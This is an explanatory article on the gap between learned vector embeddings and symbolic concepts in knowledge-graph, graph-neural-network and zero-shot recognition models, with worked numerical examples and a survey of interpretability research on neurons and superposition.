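# The Gap Between Learned Embeddings and Symbolic Concepts in Graph and Relational Models

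## What are learned embeddings and symbolic descriptions, and what separates them?

An embedding is a learned list of numbers (a vector) that represents an object, word, relation or image in a machine-learning model. Neural networks store what they learn in this form. People explain what they know through symbolic descriptions, which state a concept in discrete, named parts, such as a list of attributes, a logical rule or a graph with labeled nodes and edges. The semantic gap is the difference between what a learned representation encodes and the content of a human-readable description of it. This gap affects anyone who wants to teach a model a concept by describing it or to describe what a trained model has learned.

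### Vectors and symbols

Embeddings represent similarity well. Training moves the vectors until images of the same category, or words that turn up in similar sentences, lie near each other, and a program can then compare two things by measuring a distance. In *Geometric Relational Embeddings*, Xiong (2024) accepts this but argues that plain vectors fall short on discrete or logical properties. One of Xiong's examples is that the relation mother_of implies the relation parent_of. Two nearby vectors can show that these relations are alike, but distance is the same in both directions, while the implication holds in only one because many parents are fathers. Representing that direction requires something other than distance.

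In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025) say that a symbolic language needs a set of symbols, grammatical rules for combining them without limit, and a meaning for every symbol and every permitted combination. Vectors are written in numerals, which are symbols, but arrays of numbers usually fail the requirements for combination and meaning. A symbolic description can always take another clause, while a model designed around vectors of 50 numbers has to represent everything with 50 numbers. In a "distributed" representation, a single number means almost nothing apart from the others, whereas in a "local" one, an entry might simply be the temperature.

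The complaint about fixed size applies less to language models, because they work on a sequence of vectors that gets longer as the text does. They are still open to the complaint about meaning because of how training shapes a vector space.

### Knowledge graphs, rules and the models that embed them

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples (head entity, relation, tail entity), for example (Paris, capitalOf, France). The entities are drawn as nodes, and each fact is an arrow labeled with its relation. The largest graph tested in *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?* (2021) is a benchmark based on Wikidata, with 17,137,181 facts of 535 types about 2,500,604 entities. Even graphs of this size are incomplete, and one of the main uses of embeddings is to guess the missing facts.

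Rules are statements about relations in general. They have the form "body implies head": whenever the conditions in the body hold, the fact in the head follows. (This head is the rule's conclusion and has nothing to do with the head entity of a triple.) *Logic Rules Powered Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) has a simple case, in which isCapitalOf implies isLocatedIn. Longer bodies chain facts together. If a person comes from a city, and the city lies in a country, then the person comes from that country. *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014) writes such path rules as

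B₁(a₁, a₂) ∧ B₂(a₂, a₃) ⇒ H(a₁, a₃),

where ∧ means "and" and each a stands for any entity whatever. Because of these variables, a rule applies to entities that nobody has yet added to the graph.

An embedding model replaces the names with vectors and needs a scoring function, a formula that rates how plausible a triple is. In 2013 Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, proposed a very simple one under the name TransE. Every entity gets a vector, every relation gets a vector, and the relation acts as a step through the space. The score of a triple (h, r, t) is

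d(h + r, t) = ‖h + r − t‖,

the distance between the tail and the point reached by starting at the head and adding the relation. A true triple should have a small distance.

In a two-dimensional example with invented vectors, Paris is (0.6, 0.8), capitalOf is (0.3, −0.2), and France is (0.8, 0.6). Paris plus capitalOf equals (0.9, 0.6), which is 0.1 away from France. If Japan is at (−0.6, 0.8), its distance from that sum is about 1.5, so the model ranks (Paris, capitalOf, France) above (Paris, capitalOf, Japan). Training produces such an arrangement by replacing the head or tail of a true triple with a random entity, then adjusting the vectors until the true triple's distance is smaller than the altered triple's by a set margin. With a margin of 1, the two triples above already meet this condition and would cause no further change.

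TransE works well for such a simple method. Bordes and colleagues tested it on WordNet, a dictionary-like graph of word senses, by removing one entity from each test triple and having TransE rank all 40,943 candidates to replace it. With other correct answers excluded, the removed entity ranked in the top ten 89.2% of the time, even though each entity was represented by only 20 numbers. But you couldn't tell from the six numbers in the Paris example that they represent anything about cities or governments. The names are stored in a lookup table alongside the vectors, and shuffling them wouldn't change the arithmetic.

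A graph neural network (GNN) goes about it differently, computing a node's vector from its surroundings. In one round of aggregation each node collects its neighbours' vectors, adds them up, and mixes the sum with its own vector. In a common form,

x′ᵥ = σ(A xᵥ + B Σ xᵤ),

where xᵥ is the current vector of node v, the sum runs over its neighbours u, A and B are learned matrices, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. For a knowledge graph, designers usually give each relation type its own matrix B. After two rounds a node's vector depends on nodes two steps away, and so on outwards.

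Adding up the neighbours' vectors loses information that a symbolic description would keep. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2) sum to (1, 2), and so do (1, 1) and (0, 1). No one can tell from the sum alone which pair of neighbours the node had.

### From image search to symbol grounding

The usual definition of "semantic gap" comes from image search. In *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years* (2000), Smeulders, Worring and colleagues reviewed some 200 references and blamed most of the disappointment with early systems on a failure to recognise the semantic gap. They defined it as the "lack of coincidence" between what a program can extract from visual data and what the same data mean to a user in a given situation. For instance, a program might find outdoor scenes fairly well by matching pictures with similar shades of blue in their upper parts, without any reference to sky.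 The database can only retrieve pictures with similar data, even when the user wants pictures with similar meaning.

Smeulders and colleagues distinguished the semantic gap from a "sensory gap" between an object and any recording of it. For example, two different solid objects can produce identical flat images. They also expected the semantic gap to be narrower in restricted collections, such as frontal photographs of faces, than in the mix of images on the internet.

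Duan and Kuo (2021), in *Bridging Gap between Image Pixels and Semantics via Supervision*, credit supervised learning, which trains on examples that people have labelled, with closing much of the gap between pixels and meaning. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they report that accuracy rose from 50.9% in 2010, with hand-designed features, to 90.35% in 2020. This is strong evidence that a network can attach the right name to a picture, but it hardly bears on whether anyone can read the vectors the network computes in between. Duan and Kuo also note that naming every object in an image still leaves out the relations among the objects.

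More recent authors have moved the idea inside the machine. *Overcoming the Impedance Mismatch* (2026) places the difficulty between discrete graphs and continuous vector spaces, and states that embedding an arbitrary graph must distort the distances in it. As a universal claim this is too strong, since a plain chain of entities fits on a straight line with no distortion. For loops of four or more entities it holds in ordinary Euclidean space, and the proof for four is short. Put the entities in a ring, A–B–C–D–A. A and C are two steps apart and B is one step from each, so B has to lie exactly halfway between them. So does D. That puts B and D on the same spot, although the graph has them two steps apart. (TransE does not try to preserve path lengths, so the result does not bear on it directly.)

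There is also a gap between different learned spaces. *Beyond Textual Context* (2025) describes a system that passes knowledge-graph embeddings to a language model through an adapter. Without the adapter, the language model performed slightly worse with the raw graph vectors than with the same graph written out as text. This suggests that one model may not be able to use another model's vectors well, even when both models represent the same facts.

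A decade before the image-search review, the psychologist Stevan Harnad described a difficulty that starts from symbols. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) considers systems that manipulate symbols purely by their shape, according to explicit rules. People can interpret the symbols, but Harnad asks what makes them mean anything to the system. He compares the situation to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each unknown word leads only to more unknown words and never to a thing in the world.

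Harnad proposed to solve this by tying a base set of words to perception and building the rest by combining them. Suppose someone has learned from experience to recognise horses and stripes. The description "zebra = horse & stripes" is then connected to the world through its parts, and the person could in principle identify a zebra on first seeing one. This is zero-shot recognition, which means recognising a class from a description, without any labelled examples. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the basic perceptual categories, but did not count them as symbolic because their internal patterns do not combine according to a grammar.

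### Grounding and readout

Translation between symbols and models runs in two directions. Grounding goes from symbol to model and ties a named concept to the inputs it is meant to pick out. Readout goes from model to symbol and produces a readable description of what a vector or network encodes. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* that even the word "red" needs both mappings, because people who share it can go from the word to examples and from an example back to the word.

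Ciatto and colleagues reviewed 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from trained models and 117 for injecting it. Extraction is readout, while injection is close to grounding but not the same, because a method can force a network's predictions to obey a rule about red objects without ensuring that the network's "red" picks out red objects. Bader and Hitzler, in *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, describe the two as parts of a cycle in which experts feed partial knowledge into a network, the network learns from data, and a further procedure extracts the result in symbols. But d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, warn that further training may erase rules built into a network's weights by hand.

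D'Avila Garcez and Odense argue that reading logical statements out of a network is meaningful only if there are limits on how its states may map to meanings. Without such limits, someone could take a network that always settles into one final state and declare that this state stands for any set of logical statements. The network would then "encode" that set and every other set anyone declared. They liken this to the philosopher John Searle's remark that, under a free enough mapping, the wall behind him implements the WordStar word processor. They concede that nobody has yet found general conditions for a good mapping. Harnad called the human side of this error, in which observers see in a system the meanings they have projected onto it, the "hermeneutic hall of mirrors".

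### Three demands on a translation

A useful translation must be faithful, cover the model's behaviour, and be short enough for a person to understand.

Barbiero and colleagues give a test of faithfulness that compares two ways of getting from an input to an answer. In the first, the model computes its answer and someone translates that answer into human terms. In the second, someone translates the input into human terms and a person works out the answer unaided. The translation is good for that input if the two answers match. The model is fully interpretable to that person if the answers match for every possible input, and partly interpretable if they match for only some. Coverage is the extent of this agreement.

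A symbolic description of a model must at least give the same answers as the model. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) call the ability to predict a model's outputs essential but not enough, since a person can have it without understanding how the model works inside. In Harnad's example, the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees" predicts a thermostat's behavior perfectly, but the rule isn't written anywhere in the thermostat. A description can also be faithful to the model and still be false about the world. Under one of the rules that *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) found to hold for a trained graph network, any sport at an Olympic Games is the administrative parent of those Games.

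Symbolic descriptions are not necessarily short. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) acknowledges that a large knowledge base may be no easier to explain than a large neural network, although the knowledge base does provide a proof of each conclusion that a reader can follow.

These demands can conflict. Suppose a network looks at images of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, and answers whether the image shows the digit 1. A table listing every image with the network's answer would be faithful and complete, but it would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and printing it at a billion rows a second would take some forty trillion years. The sentence "it answers yes when there is a black vertical stroke" is easier to read and also covers every image, but it is very likely wrong about some of them, such as a 7 with a steep leg. A more cautious description is "it answers yes when one column is entirely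 black and everything else is white". If the network does behave that way, this sentence is both short and faithful, but it covers only ten images.

The conflict depends on the network and the vocabulary. If the network had answered yes whenever more than half the pixels were black, one sentence would have met all three demands. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* proposes finding a small set of concepts that contains all the information relevant to the answer, and writing the table in terms of those concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts need only 1,024 rows. But someone then has to show that the ten concepts contain all the relevant information. A trained network also doesn't supply names for its concepts, so someone has to show that each name is accurate.

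## Why does a learned vector space not come with readable labels?

The individual numbers in a learned vector rarely match properties that people can name, so we usually can't label the third number in every city's vector "latitude." *Towards Interpretable Embeddings*, by Jain, Domingues and colleagues, reports no clear correspondence between the facts about an entity and the individual numbers in its vector, and introduces InterpretE, a method for deriving new vectors that do have one. There are four main obstacles to labeling the original vectors: many different sets of vectors give the same scores, one number can help to represent several things, words have sharper boundaries than vectors, and training rewards correct predictions whether or not they rest on human categories.

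### Different vectors, same scores

TransE treats a relation as a step from the head to the tail. Suppose Paris is at (1, 0), capitalOf is (0, 1), France is at (1, 1) and Japan is at (−1, 0). Paris plus capitalOf equals France and is 2.24 away from Japan. Rotating every vector by 45 degrees about the origin moves Paris to (0.71, 0.71), capitalOf to (−0.71, 0.71), France to (0, 1.41) and Japan to (−0.71, −0.71). Paris plus capitalOf still equals France and is still 2.24 away from Japan. TransE uses these distances as scores, so every score is unchanged, but any label that fitted the first coordinate before the rotation no longer fits it.

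This works for any rotation Q, because rotating a vector does not change its length:

‖Qh + Qr − Qt‖ = ‖Q(h + r − t)‖ = ‖h + r − t‖.

Adding one fixed vector to every entity, while leaving the relations alone, makes no difference either, since the head and the tail move together.

The details of the model matter here. According to the formulas collected in *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), TransE can measure distance in the ordinary way or by adding up the absolute differences along each axis. Rotation does change the second kind of distance. A gap of (1, 0) has size 1, but after a 45-degree turn it is (0.71, 0.71) and has size 1.41. The same formulas require every entity vector to have length 1, which rotation respects and shifting generally doesn't. (France at (1, 1) breaks this condition, but the argument for rotation does not depend on it.)

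RESCAL, another embedding model, allows much more freedom. It gives each relation a matrix R and scores a triple as hᵀRt. Take any invertible matrix M, meaning any stretching, slanting or turning of the space that can be undone. Replace every entity vector e with Me and every relation matrix R with (M⁻¹)ᵀRM⁻¹. Then

(Mh)ᵀ (M⁻¹)ᵀ R M⁻¹ (Mt) = hᵀRt,

because each M meets its own inverse and cancels. Slanting can take two entities at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. So the scores alone don't even fix how similar two entities look, which is the thing people most often read off an embedding. The usual limits on the size of RESCAL's vectors and matrices rule out some of these changes, but no rotations.

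DistMult is RESCAL with the matrix cut down to one number per axis, so that a triple's score is

h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + h_d r_d t_d.

Reordering the axes is harmless. So is doubling every entity's first number and dividing every relation's first number by four. A rotation, however, usually changes the scores. The reason is a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977, which *Masked prediction tasks* (2022) restates. Arrange the scores of all possible triples in a three-way block, with heads along one side, relations along another and tails along the third. DistMult writes this block as a sum of d simple terms, one per axis. Kruskal's theorem guarantees that there is only one way to do this, up to reordering and rescaling, if

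k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2d + 2.

Here A, B and C are the tables of head, relation and tail vectors, and k is the largest number such that any k columns of the table are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). DistMult uses the same entity table for heads and tails, so if that table's d columns are independent, it counts twice and contributes 2d. The relation table then only needs a k of at least 2, which means that no two of its columns are proportional.

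If a model has two axes and two relations with weights (1, 1) and (2, 2), the columns of its relation table are identical, and rotating the entities doesn't change the model's output. If the second relation's weights are (2, 3) instead, the columns are no longer proportional, so the axes are fixed. *Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* (2025) calls this kind of uniqueness the biggest advantage of three-way blocks over ordinary two-way tables.

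This advantage is real but limited. The theorem applies only to models that give exactly the same scores, and two training runs usually end with somewhat different ones. A fixed axis also has no label, so someone may know that the seventh axis will reappear in every DistMult model with these scores without knowing what it measures.

In practice, the vectors differ between training runs by more than these symmetries. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) trained seven kinds of model on standard knowledge graphs with five random seeds, the numbers that set the random parts of training, such as the starting vectors. To compare two runs, they listed each entity's nearest neighbours in both spaces and measured how much the lists overlapped. Rotating, shifting or evenly scaling a space doesn't change these lists, so they would overlap completely if two runs differed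 only in those ways. They found that the spaces varied greatly between runs, even for models that predicted well. Changing only the order of the training triples caused about as much instability as changing only the starting vectors. A description of one run's geometry may therefore not hold for another run of the same model on the same data.

### Can data alone fix the axes?

A vector is called disentangled if each of its numbers tracks one independent factor behind the data, such as the size or brightness of an object in a picture. Many researchers hoped that networks could learn such vectors from unlabelled data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proved that this is impossible without assumptions about the model and the data, because any set of two or more independent factors has infinitely many alternatives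 that mix all the original factors together and have exactly the same statistics.

The simplest case is when size and brightness are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points that looks the same after a 45-degree turn. The turned axes correspond to "size plus brightness" and "brightness minus size" (up to scale), which are also independent and follow bell curves. A model built on the turned axes can generate exactly the same pictures, so we can't tell which pair is the original, however many pictures we have.

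Extra information can distinguish the original axes from the turned ones. Suppose the pictures come from two cameras, the data record which camera took each one, and size varies twice as widely in the second camera's pictures. That camera's cloud is then an ellipse, and the turned axes are correlated within it, so anyone who assumes that the factors are independent for each camera can rule those axes out. Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved a general result of this sort in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2020). If an observed variable, such as a time stamp or a class label, changes the factors' distributions in enough different ways, the data can determine the factors, except for their order and the scale on which each is measured. *Masked prediction tasks* gives related guarantees for some models that learn by predicting hidden parts of their data.

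A representation is identifiable if the data and training objective determine it uniquely, up to harmless changes. Identifiability makes naming the axes worthwhile, because the names will still fit after retraining, but it doesn't provide the names.

Another, more practical reply to the symmetry argument is that most neural networks are not symmetric. Graph neural networks and language models apply a non-linear function to each number separately. For example, a function that turns negative numbers into zero sends (1, −1) to (1, 0). If the vector is first turned by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the function does not change, and turning it back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the axes matter to the computation in these layers. A penalty on the sum of absolute values also favours particular axes, since (1, 0) has a smaller penalty than the same vector turned to (0.71, 0.71).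 The popular optimiser Adam favours particular axes too, because it adjusts the step size for each number separately. These effects don't ensure that a favoured axis matches a human concept, but they are a good reason to check those axes first.

### One number, several features

A neuron is a single number inside a network, taken after the non-linear function, and it "fires" when it is far from zero. Researchers who looked at neurons one by one often found them polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

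The leading explanation has been superposition, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic worked out in 2022 on small networks with artificial data. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to each other.

Three features can share two neurons if their directions are spread evenly around a circle: a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network multiplies the current vector by that feature's direction, number by number, adds up the products and sets a negative total to zero. If only a is present, the readings are 1 for a and 0 for the others, which is correct. If a and b are present together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0 for c and 0.5 for both a and b, half what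 they should be. The scheme works well when features are sparse, because two of them seldom appear together. But the first neuron is involved in all three features, so no single label fits it.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen, and the simplest is a rotation. Two features at right angles fit into two neurons without overlapping, but if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features. Once someone finds the angle, they can undo the rotation exactly. Under superposition, however, the network could have packed its features in many almost equally good ways, so researchers who accept superposition usually train a second model to separate the first model's features.

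In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread its main examples. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find several of them. One was a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to extract. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. The cat-and-car neuron turned out to respond to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

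Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with a more modern architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things as superposition would suggest. This is probably the strongest part of the case, because it changes the architecture and observes the result, although people still judge which neurons are "easily interpretable".

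Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models come to respond to odd-looking combinations by gradually extending to neighbouring patterns. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak firings one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

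Other results support this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as the ones researchers get by training a separate unpacking model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. In a Llama model, one neuron responds both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to the Gospel writer John. These inputs have nothing else in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one concept, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

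In November, Goodfire published a technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many specialised subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity in those subnetworks raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that far outweighed the rest, though Tigges and colleagues concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

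The reception was mixed. According to the news report on Cammarata's essay, which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the work was interesting but not a significant update. The November papers, which came after these comments, address Potts's criticism better than Hilton's, because a label for every neuron would still not explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer together.

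*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replies to that point in more detail, applying the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model must keep for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more. Under Goodfire's rule, Goodfire's own test model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, up from 7.8%, once the subnetwork that handles every token is included. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate, so the reply concerns the length of an explanation more than the accuracy of its labels.

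Even if Cammarata is right, the conclusion may apply only to neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find packing of this kind in a language model's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, but not in its neurons. Two of Linsefors's reasons are that packing features everywhere would create too much interference and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. An entity vector in TransE is more like the residual stream than like a layer of neurons, because no non-linear function acts on its numbers one at a time. Finding readable neurons in a language model would therefore tell us little about whether the columns of a TransE table can be labeled.

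### Graded vectors and crisp words

Even if someone finds an axis that tracks a human property, positions along it vary by degree, while the word for that property usually either applies or doesn't. A colour can move from red to orange in steps too small to see, but a rule that begins "if the object is red" needs a yes or a no.

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposes conceptual spaces as a way to connect vector spaces and symbolic concepts. As Jain and colleagues summarise it, each dimension is a quality that people understand, such as weight or height. Colour has three dimensions: hue, which is circular, saturation and brightness. A point represents a possible individual, and a region represents a property. Gärdenfors adds that natural properties fill convex regions, so anything between two red points is also red.

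Regions can express one-way relations, which distances can't. If every point in the region for "sparrow" also lies in the region for "bird", then being a sparrow implies being a bird, but not the reverse. Xiong found that plain vectors lack this kind of relation.

Dividing a continuous space into named categories creates boundaries. If a typical red has a hue of 0 degrees, a typical orange has a hue of 40, and every hue takes the name of the nearer one, the boundary falls at 20 degrees. Hues of 19 and 21 degrees then get different names although they are almost indistinguishable, while 1 and 19 get the same name despite being far apart. A model that uses the exact hue can treat 1 and 19 differently, and a description containing only the words "red" and "orange" will not predict when it does. More color words would help but would make the description longer. Graded terms such as "fairly red"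 would also help, although a reader would then need to know how the grades combine in a rule.

The person who sets up a conceptual space picks dimensions that already have meanings and then draws regions in them. With a trained embedding, someone has to find the regions after training, and nothing guarantees that the entities sharing a property will form a single convex region.

### Training for prediction

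The last obstacle is the training objective. TransE learns to rank true triples above altered ones, and word-embedding programs such as word2vec learn to predict which words occur near each other. If a model can rank France above Japan without features that correspond to "city" or "government", its training does not require it to develop them. Similarly, a V shape shared by cats and cars may help an image classifier even if no one would think to use that category in a description.

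The best reply is that human categories often help with prediction, and then they can appear uninvited. The standard example is the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen". In word2vec's vectors, king − man + woman lands close to queen, although nobody trained the program to solve analogies. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, traces the effect to statistics of how often words occur together. The main quantity is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word w and a context word c occur together than they would by chance:

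PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] = log [p(c | w) / p(c)].

If each word's vector were the list of its PMI values, one for every context word c, subtracting man's list from king's would cancel p(c) and leave log [p(c | king) / p(c | man)]. With invented frequencies, if "throne" appears near "king" 2% of the time and near "man" 0.1% of the time, the entry for "throne" is log 20. If "throne" is also 20 times as common near "queen" as near "woman", queen − woman has the same entry. If the two ratios match for every context word, king − man equals queen − woman, which is the analogy. In real text, these ratios match only roughly, and real embeddings compress the lists into far fewer numbers, so king − man + woman lands only near queen.

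Allen extends the idea to knowledge graphs by sorting relations into types and working out the geometric pattern each type should produce. A model predicts a relation better when its way of representing that relation is closer to the expected pattern. So training for prediction can produce geometry with a human meaning, at least where that meaning corresponds to a regularity in the data.

But in the king and queen example, the names belong to the words and existed before training. Someone finds the direction for royalty by subtracting one word's vector from another's. If no pair of known words identifies a direction, it stays unnamed until someone works out what it does.

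## How can a model recognise a class from attributes, word vectors or a graph alone?

Zero-shot recognition is a strict test of grounding because the model must apply an existing name to the right images using only a description that links the new class to classes it was trained on. Between 2009 and 2018, researchers tried three main kinds of description: a list of attributes, the word vector of the class's name, and the class's position in a graph. Newer methods have largely replaced these, but the older ones are simple enough that we can see where the mapping from words to images fails.

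### Attributes

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, described animals by attributes such as "furry", "white" and "eats bamboo". Their dataset, Animals with Attributes, contains 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, 40 for training and 10 for testing. The 85 attribute values for each animal come from an older cognitive science table, according to the dataset's download page, ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009).

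Their main method, direct attribute prediction (DAP), trains one classifier per attribute on images of the 40 seen animals, labelling each image with the attributes of its class. For a new image, the classifiers output a probability for each attribute. DAP then compares these probabilities with each unseen class's "signature", its row of attribute values, and picks the class that fits best. To add a class, a person only has to write its signature. *Zero Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (2014) describes the benefit as direct human control over the definition of the class.

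In a large comparison of methods, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, write the rule as choosing the class c with the largest value of

∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ).

Here aₘᶜ is class c's value for attribute m (present or absent), p(aₘᶜ | x) is the probability of that value given the image x, and p(aₘᶜ) is the share of training classes that have that value. The symbol ∏ means that DAP multiplies the fractions for all the attributes.

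Suppose zebra and horse are both unseen and the only attributes are stripes and hooves. Of the training classes, 20% have stripes and 40% have hooves. For one photograph, the classifiers give 0.8 for stripes and 0.9 for hooves. The scores are

zebra: (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.9 / 0.4) = 9,
horse: (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.4) ≈ 0.56,

so DAP picks zebra. Hooves make no difference to the choice, since both animals have them. If the probability of stripes were only 0.3, DAP would still pick zebra, because 0.3 is above the 20% that we'd expect without looking at the picture.

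This is close to Harnad's description of a zebra as "horse & stripes", but with probabilities instead of definite answers. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the attributes are independent, and *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015) points out that they generally aren't. If we added "black and white" to the example with the same numbers as "stripes", zebra's lead over horse would grow from 16:1 to 256:1, even if the new classifier were responding to the same pattern in the image.

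According to Gao's (2016) course slides on the paper, DAP identified the correct animal among ten unseen ones 40.5% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and an ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples got 65.9%. An indirect version, which first estimates how much the image resembles each seen animal and then infers the attributes from those animals, got 27.8%. So a list of attributes can provide much of the information a model needs to recognise an animal, but far from all of it.

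### Word vectors

Filling in 85 values is manageable for 50 animals, but nobody has done it for the 21,000 or so classes of the full ImageNet. Word vectors cost much less, because a program can learn them from ordinary text. Frome, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *DeViSE*, trained a model to match images with the vectors of their class names. In the notation of Xian and colleagues, the score for image x and class y is

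F(x, y; W) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y),

where θ(x) is the list of features that an image network computes, φ(y) is the class's word vector, and W is a learned matrix. This form is called bilinear because the score is linear in the image features and also in the word vector. The matrix moves the image into the space of word vectors, and the score is the dot product of the result with φ(y).

Suppose W maps a training photograph of a tiger to (0.6, 0.9). If the word vector for "tiger" is (0.6, 0.8) and the one for "lion" is (0.8, 0.6), their dot products with the mapped image give tiger a score of 1.08 and lion 1.02. DeViSE's ranking loss adds a penalty whenever the right class doesn't outscore a wrong one by a set margin. With a margin of 0.1, tiger's lead of 0.06 is 0.04 too small, so the example adds a penalty of 0.04 and training adjusts W. After training, the model can score images against the word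 vector for "zebra" in the same way, even if no zebra images were used to train W.

Frome and colleagues reported hit rates of up to 10% across thousands of unseen labels, far above chance. But a word vector reflects how people use a word, and "zebra" may appear near "giraffe" in text because both animals live on the savannah. DeViSE can use such a similarity only if the images of the seen classes follow the same pattern.

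### A graph of classes

Wang, Ye and Gupta (2018), in *Zero-shot Recognition via Semantic Embeddings and Knowledge Graphs*, added explicit relations between classes. They took about 30,000 nodes from WordNet, gave each the word vector of its name, and trained a six-layer GNN to output a classifier for every node. In an ordinary image network, the last layer holds one list of weights per class, and the dot product of those weights with the image features gives the class's score. The GNN was trained on 1,000 seen ImageNet classes to minimise the mean squared error between its output and these weights. For an unseen class, the GNN's output serves as the classifier.

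On the roughly 1,500 unseen classes within two WordNet links of a seen one, the GNN's top answer was right 19.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the best earlier method. Wang and colleagues tested whether the links mattered on a smaller dataset with 88 unseen classes and a different graph. Accuracy was 10.8% with the real graph and 1.0%, about chance, with random links. Removing 5–10% of the links barely changed accuracy, but removing more than 30% reduced it sharply.

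This is good evidence that the network used the graph, but it used only part of the information in it. Wang and colleagues replaced every directed link with an undirected one, so "a zebra is an equine" and "an equine is a zebra" became the same link. Kampffmeyer, Chen and colleagues (2018) restored the direction in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Propagation for Zero-Shot Learning* by handling a node's ancestors and descendants separately. In their network this raised accuracy on the nearby classes from 26.0% to 26.6%, so most of the graph's benefit seems to come from which classes are connected.

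They also argued that deep propagation works against the task. Each layer averages a node's vector with its neighbours' vectors, which makes connected nodes more alike. Take three nodes in a chain, A–B–C, with the values 0, 3 and 9. If every node takes the average of itself and its neighbours, the values become 1.5, 4 and 6, and after another round 2.75, 3.83 and 5. The gap between A and C halves each time, from 9 to 4.5 to 2.25. Similar values are useful when neighbouring nodes should all get the same label, but here each class needs a classifier of its own. (Real layers also apply learned weights and a non-linear function, which can slow this down.)

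Wang and colleagues had found the opposite, with accuracy rising from 5.3% with two layers to 10.8% with six, but they also changed the width of the layers. When Kampffmeyer and colleagues kept the width fixed, accuracy on the nearby ImageNet classes fell slightly, as predicted, from 24.8% with one hidden layer to 24.2% with two and 23.9% with three. Training for longer had a larger effect. Ten times as many passes through the data raised the accuracy of their own version of Wang's network from 21.4% to 23.5%.

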